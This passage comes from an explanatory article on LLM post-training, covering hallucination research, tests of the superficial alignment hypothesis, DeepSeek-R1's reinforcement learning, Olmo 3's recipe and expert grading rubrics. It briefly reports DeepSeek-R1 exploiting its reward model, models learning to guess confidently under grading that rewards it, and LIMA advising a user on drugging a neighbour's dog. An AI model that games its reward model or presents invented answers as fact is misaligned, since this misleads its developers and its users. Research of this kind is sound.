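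It's uncertain how much of this happened in real chatbots. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on answers of a few words, and the harm appeared only after many passes over the training data. Meta made two passes over its demonstrations, and so did OpenAI for the model from which InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started, although pass counts are hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's developers acted on the risk by matching the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had already learned.

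As a remedy, the Google team tried replacing the answers to all the unknown questions in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered only 58.7 percent of the test questions, but it got 61.8 percent of those right, and further training no longer reduced its accuracy. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know", but someone must first find out which questions it can't answer. Schulman's team had an easier case with ChatGPT's inability to send email, because it was the same in every conversation.

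### Exams that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues instead argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining and persist because of how developers grade their models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues begin their account of pretraining with a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. A language model can do this if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, apart from small corrections, the share of false statements a model writes is at least twice the share it sorts wrongly. A model can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if it hasn't seen them. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a standard way to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20 percent of birthdays appear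 only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in its training data is true.

Post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some credit, though perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. A developer who trains for high scores on these tests, or picks the version that scores best, will tend to get a model that guesses.

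They propose stating a confidence level t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. With probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a mistake costs one point. At t = 0.9, it costs nine.

The Google experiment shows how much the choice matters. These are the results for its two half-and-half models at their best points, per 100 questions:

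| Answers to unknown questions in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if a mistake costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36.3 | 13.9 |

The model that admitted ignorance made well under half as many mistakes, and under the usual grading it looks worse.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better strategy under such grading, a result they call trivial, but they do not report training a model under different rules to see whether it stops guessing. Their explanation also fits 2022 less well, because OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by people's ratings. But people can reward guessing too. A rater who can't check an answer may well rate a confident invention above an honest refusal, much as the crowd workers did with the imitations of ChatGPT.

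The two explanations are largely compatible because they concern different stages, and Kalai and colleagues cite the Google experiment without disputing it. Neither can be the full explanation. PaLM 2-S placed Benedict in Louisiana before any fine-tuning, although its few-shot prompts contained only answered questions, which encouraged it to guess. InstructGPT invented facts more often after training on the rankings than after training on the demonstrations, at least in tasks like summarization, where the prompt contained the facts.

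They differ more over what to fix. Schulman's argument implies that demonstrations should match what the model knows, which a developer can arrange alone. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the tests used to compare models. Even if a developer relabeled every unknown fact, releasing the version with the highest accuracy would still mean rejecting the more honest of Google's two models.

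## 2023–2026: does fine-tuning teach the model or draw out what it knows?

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but not its accuracy. That would make sense if fine-tuning mainly affects which existing abilities a model uses, as OpenAI suggested about InstructGPT in 2022. Researchers have tested this idea since 2023, and they disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as an ability the model already has.

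### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a group at Meta and three universities, named the idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that models learn their knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write worksheets, web articles and helpful replies. On this view, fine-tuning only has to get it to produce the helpful replies, so a small set of examples should be enough.

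The group fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning:

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites) | 400 | 527 |
| wikiHow (how-to articles) | 200 | 1,811 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 | 274 |
| An academic collection of tasks | 50 | 92 |

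They wanted varied questions and answers in a uniform style. They took highly rated questions and their top answers from Stack Exchange, and dropped answers that were short, very long, written in the first person or full of references to other posts.

The LIMA model was trained on only a thousand examples, but their answers add up to about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than the demonstrations for InstructGPT.

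Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts.

| Other model | LIMA's answer was as good or better | The other answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 58% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |

Ties count for LIMA here, so it would score above 50 percent against an equally good model. The other products also had different base models, so it is hard to say how much of each result came from fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem in one comparison by fine-tuning LIMA's base model, LLaMA, on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA.

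In smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on a scale of 1 to 6. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grade, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point.

LIMA had not been trained on any conversations, and when the researchers chatted with it, 15 of its 42 replies failed. After they added 30 conversations to the training data, only 1 of 46 failed. Schulman recalled that a similar number of examples taught ChatGPT what it could not do. A model probably couldn't learn to converse from 30 examples unless it could almost do so already.

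Zhou and colleagues say LIMA was less robust than commercial products. It told one user which drug to slip to a neighbor's barking dog and what form to buy it in. A larger weakness in the evidence is that people or models judged nearly all of these answers by reading them, as the crowd workers had with the imitations of ChatGPT, and *LIMA* reports no test of arithmetic or programming.

### Which words fine-tuning changes

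Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token. They had the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answer a question, always choosing its most likely next token. At each point, they gave the base model the question and the chat model's answer so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the token that the chat model wrote next.

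Across 1,000 questions, the fine-tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The remaining 7.8 percent were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or that began a refusal, such as "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the base model's choices matched for the name "Chihuahua" and for most of the facts about the animal's size. The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. The base model could fluently finish an answer that began "Thank you for asking! The".

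This fits the hypothesis, but the percentages are easy to overrate. In an answer of 250 tokens, 7.8 percent is about 20 tokens that the base model did not rank in its top three. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weak chess program that might choose the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time, though knowing which of its moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

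### A prompt instead of training

Lin and colleagues also tried to reproduce the chat model's behavior without any training. They wrote a fixed 671-word prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gave three questions with sample answers. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated their safety. The table gives the averages.

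| Base model | With a simple template | With the fixed prompt | Fine-tuned by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With two of the three models, the prompt did better than the developer's own fine-tuning. But it worked partly because it reflected what people like in an answer, which OpenAI had paid annotators to find out when fine-tuning ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues had noticed that ChatGPT often answers in lists, presumably because of the human feedback behind its reward model, and they wrote their three answers in that style. When they gave the smaller Llama 2 plain examples without the description, it averaged only 3.18.

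Lin and colleagues add that fine-tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and models that act as agents. The prompt's success was also hard to repeat on newer models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the prompt on MT-Bench, a set of questions each with a follow-up. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10.

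| Base model | First question: prompt | First question: fine-tuned | Follow-up: prompt | Follow-up: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 0.1, 7 billion | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

For the models in the first two rows, which Lin and colleagues had tested, the prompt compared well with fine-tuning on first questions. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the prompted score barely changed while the fine-tuned score rose by 1.6 points. Meta's later post-training seems to have done something that this prompt could not. The follow-up scores are poor partly because the prompt contained no conversations. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to its examples, a smaller Llama model's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the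 7.73 of its fine-tuned version.

They also found that the way software picks tokens mattered a great deal. With no examples, a newer version of Mistral scored 6.52 on first questions, close to the 6.99 it got with the prompt, as long as the software always took the most likely token and penalized repetition. With more random picks, the base model got much worse, while the fine-tuned one barely changed. One effect of fine-tuning, then, is to make a good answer likely on every run. GPT-3 had lacked that consistency, and explained the Python function on about half of its attempts.

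### Answers without the questions

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model which answer goes with which request. Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford instead fine-tuned two base models on LIMA's answers without the requests, so the training taught only what answers in general look like. They then had a language model judge the results against the same base models fine-tuned in the usual way. A win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality.

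| Training | Llama 2, 7 billion | OLMo, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without the questions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems with their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes with the names of the dishes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Requests for Python code with the code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games with the players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |

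The models could apparently already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking how often

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x)

where x is a request, y its proper answer, and y′ a good answer to some other request. The Llama 2 base model gave the proper answer the higher probability 80.4 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned version did so 77.4 percent of the time. The base model knew which answer belonged to the question about as well as the fine-tuned one did. It rarely wrote that answer because it gave even more probability to things that were not answers at all, such as another question.

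Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect with examples in prompts. Showing Mistral three answers without their questions helped nearly as much as showing it complete examples. It performed worse when the three answers were paired with the wrong questions than when it was given no examples.

The lower rows of the table include a model trained only on poems, which did not reply to everything in verse. When asked how the US states got their names, it wrote ordinary prose about geographical features and early settlers. Only the chess training failed, because the model trained on it answered nearly everything with a chess game.

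Finally, Hewitt and colleagues replaced training with three handwritten rules that adjusted the base model's probabilities as it wrote. The first steadily raised the chance of ending the answer as it grew longer, the second made words already used less likely, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens throughout the answer. For example, the third rule made "I" and "We" less likely because the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals with them. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4 percent of the comparisons, up from 2.4 percent, and it did clearly worse when the researchers removed any one rule.

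So it takes very little to get a base model to respond to a request. But the responses lost three in four comparisons with those of a model fine-tuned on only about a thousand examples, and that model was clearly worse than the best commercial chatbots.

### Mathematics keeps improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that all this evidence came from chat, where style counts for a lot. Two of the three worked at Scale AI, and the third did the research there. Scale sells human-written training data, so it had a commercial interest in showing that more examples help, but the tests were public and others can rerun them.

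The researchers fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of a single skill, such as school mathematics, programming, or questions that need two facts. Scores kept rising as they added examples, and roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D the number of examples, and b a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Such a curve has to flatten eventually, because no score can pass 100 percent.

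They also had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, sort the mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling for as long as the researchers had examples to add.

They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions, and the math copy solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the math copy's 0.24 percent of the time. A preference test like the one in *LIMA* would have picked the copy that was worse at math.

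The group also tested whether models could learn new facts, using 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model correctly answered 37 percent of the questions that combined an event with another fact. A copy that had first practiced two-step questions answered 55 percent correctly. But the practiced copy had already done better before it saw any news, answering 32 percent of the simple questions correctly, compared with the base model's 8 percent. The practice data contained no recent news, so that early lead must have come from better use of what the model already knew or from better guesses.

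Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification", but they argue against a stricter version than Zhou and colleagues proposed. *LIMA* says that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining, which Raghavendra and colleagues restate as "entirely". A rising score also doesn't prove that the model is gaining an ability. The model might be learning to use an existing one more reliably, a possibility they mention in passing.

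### How much the last layer can do

To put a number on the superficial part, researchers need a rule for what counts as superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew the line at a model's last layer. This layer multiplies the result of all the earlier calculations, h, by a large table of numbers, W, to get a score for every possible next token. The researchers left the rest of the Llama 2 base model alone and trained only a correction to that table, ΔW, so that the scores

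(W + ΔW) × h

led to nearly the same probabilities as those of the Llama 2 chat model. The correction can favor some tokens over others, but it can't change how the model relates the words of a problem to one another. Chen and colleagues therefore count whatever it recovers as superficial.

| Model and test | Base model | With a new last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, math problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
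| 13 billion, math problems solved | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7 billion, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13 billion, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| 7 billion, harmful replies to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 billion, harmful replies to harmful requests | 80% | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, the superficial part accounts for all of the improvement in safety, 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness and 58 percent of the improvement in mathematics.

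In one of their examples, a customer buys donuts for $204, cupcakes for $160 and cheesecakes for $330, a total of $694. The base model skipped most of the steps and got $203. With the new last layer, it set out each multiplication correctly, as the chat model did, but gave the total as $894. A count like Lin and colleagues' would give that one wrong digit no more weight than a word like "Thank".

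The percentages depend on Chen and colleagues' choice of the last layer as the dividing line, and they give no strong reason for that choice. They also trained the correction on questions from the same four collections they used for testing, including 1,000 math problems. That training gave the correction an advantage over LIMA's examples and Lin's prompt, both of which it beat on mathematics.

### The shortest program that does the job

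By 2025, each side had evidence and its own idea of what "superficial" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed program length as a common measure in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how long a program must be to do a task well, and how much shorter it can be if it can call a pretrained model.

A task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and a correct answer scores 1. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

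C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Here P stands for any program. To solve 90 percent of school math problems from scratch, a program would need to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can also use the parameters θ of a pretrained model, which do not count toward its length, the complexity becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

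The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the amount of information about the task that the model already contains. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, but any program that reaches it gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs by putting examples in a prompt, fine-tuning the model on a few examples, or adding a small set of new parameters. A program's length includes the Python script and any examples or parameters it carries, but not standard software libraries.

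The researchers compressed the examples with the model itself, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50 percent and about 10 bits at 0.1 percent. This is the fine-tuning loss, measured in bits. Text that the model already expects takes almost no space.

They tested three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. Without help, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems.

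| Model and task | Score reached | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 34.4 points, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |

The 151 kilobytes are about the size of one photograph in a standard image collection. Olmo 3 7B had already trained on about 24 terabytes of text, more than a hundred million times as much. The Python script that runs the model takes up most of the shortest programs, leaving very little room for information about the task.

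#### What post-training changed

The researchers also compared versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B from before any training, after pretraining and after post-training. No program they tried got the untrained Olmo above 1.1 percent on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6 percent, but it was about 5 million bits long. For SmolLM3, the score leveled off only with programs of some 6 gigabytes, about the size of the model. After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, hardly improved either model's results.

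Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach. But post-training seems to have done more than that in their experiments. SmolLM3's best score rose after post-training from 58.4 to 82.8 percent in mathematics, and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent in following precise instructions such as "do not use commas". Either post-training added ability, or the researchers missed much better programs for the pretrained model.

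The comparison also gives little evidence about training on the scale of InstructGPT's. SmolLM3's post-training data came to 37.5 billion tokens and included material made from the two tests' own training questions or rules. Its developers had trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the first stage of pretraining and post-training. In most experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used pretrained models from the end of that first stage. If they did so here, some of the change came from the middle stage.

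#### How both sides can be right

The choice of target score δ explains much of the dispute. A program of a few hundred bytes raised Olmo 3 32B from below 30 percent to 72 percent, the kind of jump that LIMA emphasized. Another 150 kilobytes added six points, and much larger programs added almost nothing more. Raghavendra and colleagues asked how much data it takes before a model stops improving, which concerns the upper end of the same curve, where small gains take many more bytes.

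The new measure casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' approach. Giving Olmo 3 7B a new last layer took a long program and produced a poor score, so changing the last layer is a bad way to look for improvements that need only a short program. A short program that works some other way may still recover what a new last layer doesn't.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. They see no principled way to choose, so they prefer to report the whole curve. They also cannot measure C(T, δ) without a model, because no one knows the shortest program that does school mathematics from scratch. So although they define exactly how much information a model holds about a task, the amount remains unknown.

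The length of a program also doesn't measure the work of finding it. If GPT-3 could encode the InstructGPT annotators' demonstrations at an average of 3 bits per token, they would compress to about 230 kilobytes. There are about 7 million ways to rank nine answers, counting ties, so each ranking holds less than 23 bits, and all 33,207 of them hold less than 100 kilobytes. Everything the annotators contributed might take up no more space than a few photo files. But OpenAI could not have guessed those bits, and it took about 40 people to produce them.

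### Rising scores can mean either

A short program could also teach a model something new, if what it has to learn is simple. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure how much a model takes in from its training examples. One of them is Jan Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic. Their measure adds up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtracts what the same number of examples would cost the finished model:

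(sum of losses on n new examples during training) − n × (average loss of the final model on unseen examples)

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples, and its loss averages 5 bits on the first hundred and 1 bit on the rest, for a total of 1,400 bits. If the final model needs 1 bit for each unseen example, 1,000 of them would take 1,000 bits. The difference is the 400 bits it has learned that help with new examples. If the answers were random, the difference would be near zero, because memorizing them wouldn't help with new examples.

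Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy can rise with more data whether training draws out an ability or teaches one, and that the model's score before training may be the same in both cases. This weakens the inference from Raghavendra's curves. Donoway's group expects the information a model absorbs to grow differently with the amount of data in each case, but they worked out the theory on simplified models, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's training drew out abilities or taught them.

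*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between demonstrations and reinforcement learning does not determine whether training draws out existing abilities or creates new ones. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model may only make existing behavior more common. InstructGPT's training included a penalty for drifting, but a small one. The question is more open for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which trained at length on problems with checkable answers.

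### Had the base models already read chatbot text?

Most of these experiments used base models newer than ChatGPT, so their results may not apply to GPT-3. Chatbot transcripts had begun to spread across the web, and Hewitt and colleagues write that adding instruction data to pretraining was "becoming common". A base model trained on many assistant replies will need little prompting to produce one. A short prompt might then draw out what the model had learned from ChatGPT, and so indirectly from OpenAI's contractors.

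Developers now also use language models to write pretraining text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes experiments in which models rewrote web pages in forms such as tutorials. One set, written by Meta's Llama 3.2, had more than 10 million documents. The researchers checked them for overlap with test questions and flagged only 0.057 percent, but that check doesn't measure how closely the text resembles a chatbot's answers. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the models used for the 151-kilobyte result, date from 2025 and could easily have been trained on such material.

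The earlier studies are less exposed to this problem. Meta released LLaMA, the model LIMA was built on, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, and says Llama 2's pretraining text ends in September 2022. Neither model's pretraining text can have contained much of ChatGPT's output, although it could have included older instruction data such as FLAN's. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo as their second model because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. After training on answers alone, OLMo did about as well as Llama 2. Its pretraining text could still have included some chatbot text from the web.

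GPT-4 is a better test. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open collection of pretraining text, OpenAI disclosed that most of GPT-4's data came from before September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with very little from later. The base model still scored 7.96 out of 10 on first questions with Lin's prompt, so a base model evidently doesn't need to have read chatbot transcripts to act as an assistant. However, GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, and its pretraining data included a little of GSM8K.

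A more extreme case is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. According to *Introducing talkie*, its makers turned it into a conversation partner without modern chat transcripts or instruction data. The model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, says that the examples used for this came from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But the makers then used a modern language model to judge talkie's replies in reinforcement learning, and Willison quotes them describing a last round of fine-tuning on conversations between talkie and Anthropic's Claude. They admit that this modern help shaped its behavior, and a smaller version began to speak in listicles after reinforcement learning.

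The talkie project shows that chatbot text in pretraining isn't necessary, but it doesn't show how little fine-tuning would have been enough. Its makers have released a matching base model trained on modern text. Someone could fine-tune both base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples, or give both the same prompt, to see how much the modern text helps.

The best evidence about GPT-3 is still the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the model learned to follow instructions from examples it had mostly written itself. A prompt alone drew out less from GPT-3, and OpenAI's annotators clearly preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3. With Lin's prompt, however, the largest Llama 2 base model scored as well as Meta's chat version. Llama 2's better pretraining could explain the difference, as could the use of GPT-4 instead of humans as the judge.

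## 2024–2026: expert contractors, grading rubrics and automatic checks

When Meta moved its budget from written answers to comparisons in 2023, people still judged the model's work. For some tasks, software can check the work instead, by comparing a math answer with the known one or running tests on a computer program. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a base model could improve substantially with such checks and no demonstrations.

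### Learning to reason without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek built on the same base model, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The researchers placed each question in a short text that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant, much as GPT-3's users had done in 2020. The text included an instruction to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Software then rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags, but did not assess the content of the reasoning.

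The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. PPO needs a separate model to estimate how much reward to expect. With GRPO, the model answers the same question 16 times, and each answer with reward r gets the value

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose all 16 answers use the tags properly, and the 4 right ones earn 1 point while the rest earn 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

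If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but the chance is under 2 percent if it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

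DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6 percent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students. R1-Zero, the model trained from it, reached 77.9 percent after training on about 5.3 million of its own answers, about twenty times as many as InstructGPT wrote during PPO. During training, the answers grew much longer, and the model began to check and revise its work. In one answer, it stops in the middle of an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the beginning.

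DeepSeek concludes that the key to such abilities is hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale annotation. But people had written the problems and their solutions, and "no demonstrations" applies only to post-training. The researchers acknowledge that the base model's pretraining text contained much step-by-step reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Some of what OpenAI's contractors had taught those models may have reached R1-Zero through those pages.

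### What the examples added

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. For R1, the model intended for users, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek picked the best of the model's own answers for this round and added material on other subjects.

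Scores are in percent. The last column shows how often a judging model preferred the answer over a reference model's answer, after correcting for length.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Following precise instructions | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
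| After the larger round of fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1, after reinforcement learning that included preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training on the examples produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then raised its mathematics score by 15 points but barely improved how well it followed instructions. These results could mean that a model learns how to present its answers from demonstrations and how to find them from rewards.

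That goes too far, because the split depends on what DeepSeek put into each stage. The version trained only on examples solved 59 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 15.6 percent for the base model, so examples of good reasoning also greatly improved its mathematics. Those examples may themselves have depended partly on reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek used reasoning that R1-Zero had discovered to train other models. Rewards can also improve presentation. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language and accepted slightly lower scores as a result.

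The final jump in the chat score came from a stage that included a reward model for helpfulness, trained without human annotators' comparisons. Instead, DeepSeek had its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times in shuffled order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made winners and losers about equally long overall, to guard against the wordiness that OpenAI had seen in ChatGPT. They used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because R1 began to exploit the reward model when training went on longer. Part of the jump may reflect preferences that judging models share, since a model also graded the test.

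DeepSeek still relied on people for tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable reward. For these tasks, annotators helped create examples, and the researchers ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

Worked examples in the prompt had helped GPT-3, but they consistently made R1 perform worse, so DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem without them.

### An open recipe with almost no handwritten answers

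The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its models' training data, so anyone can look up where each part came from. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the post-training of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in three steps:

| Step | Amount | Who wrote the answers | What decided which were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | Mostly the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Filters, including software tests for code |
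| Training on pairs of answers | 200,000 pairs | A large and a small Qwen model | The large model's answer always counted as better |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Olmo 3 itself | Known answers, software tests, or a Qwen model as judge |

In Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, people's writing is mainly in the prompts. About 76,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 6,647 from OpenAssistant's volunteers. Together they make up less than 4 percent of the examples. The researchers kept the questions but had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers, replacing the volunteers' own replies. The largest group, about 753,000 examples, consists of roughly 47,000 math problems, many originally written by people, with 16 machine-written solutions each.

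Nobody ranked answers for the middle step either. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. One answer in each pair came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the other from a version with 0.6 billion. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 further on the larger model's answers alone had made it worse. It improved when the researchers paired the same kind of answers with clearly worse ones, because it could still learn from the contrast between them.

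On the 2025 AIME, Olmo 3 scored 66.2 percent after fine-tuning, 70.7 after training on pairs and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. A later version with about three times as much reinforcement learning reached 78.1. Most of the final score thus came from fine-tuning, in which Olmo 3 imitated other models, but those models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

Before post-training began, the institute had also mixed instructions and reasoning examples into a late stage of the base model's training, which raised its average test score from 48.8 to 50.7. In small trials, the researchers included the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. The base model then printed those tokens in its answers, and its score on school mathematics fell from 49 percent to zero, mostly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. The researchers removed the tokens and kept the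 instructions. One of the base models used to test the superficial alignment hypothesis had therefore already been trained on the kind of tasks an assistant does.

The staff still had some say in choosing among finished versions. They asked each one a set of questions and judged the replies informally, a process they call a "vibe test".

Olmo 3's recipe is probably a poor guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. A nonprofit can copy answers from stronger models that companies have paid to develop, but a company that already has the best model has no stronger one to copy. Its own model's answers are of little use for tasks at which that model fails. The company can train on problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did, but most office work has no set answer to check against.

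### Grading an answer against a list

In *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza reports that people in the AI industry began to worry in late 2024 or early 2025 that progress was slowing. Training on human ratings had produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because software could check the results. Companies have responded by spending billions of dollars on professionals who write answer keys detailing what good work in their fields must contain.

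Such a list is a rubric. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. An expert writes a realistic task, often one that the current model gets wrong.
2. The expert writes an ideal answer.
3. The expert lists criteria for a good answer and gives each a weight. Faults get negative weights.
4. The model under training writes several answers to the task.
5. Another model reads each answer and decides, for every criterion, whether it applies.
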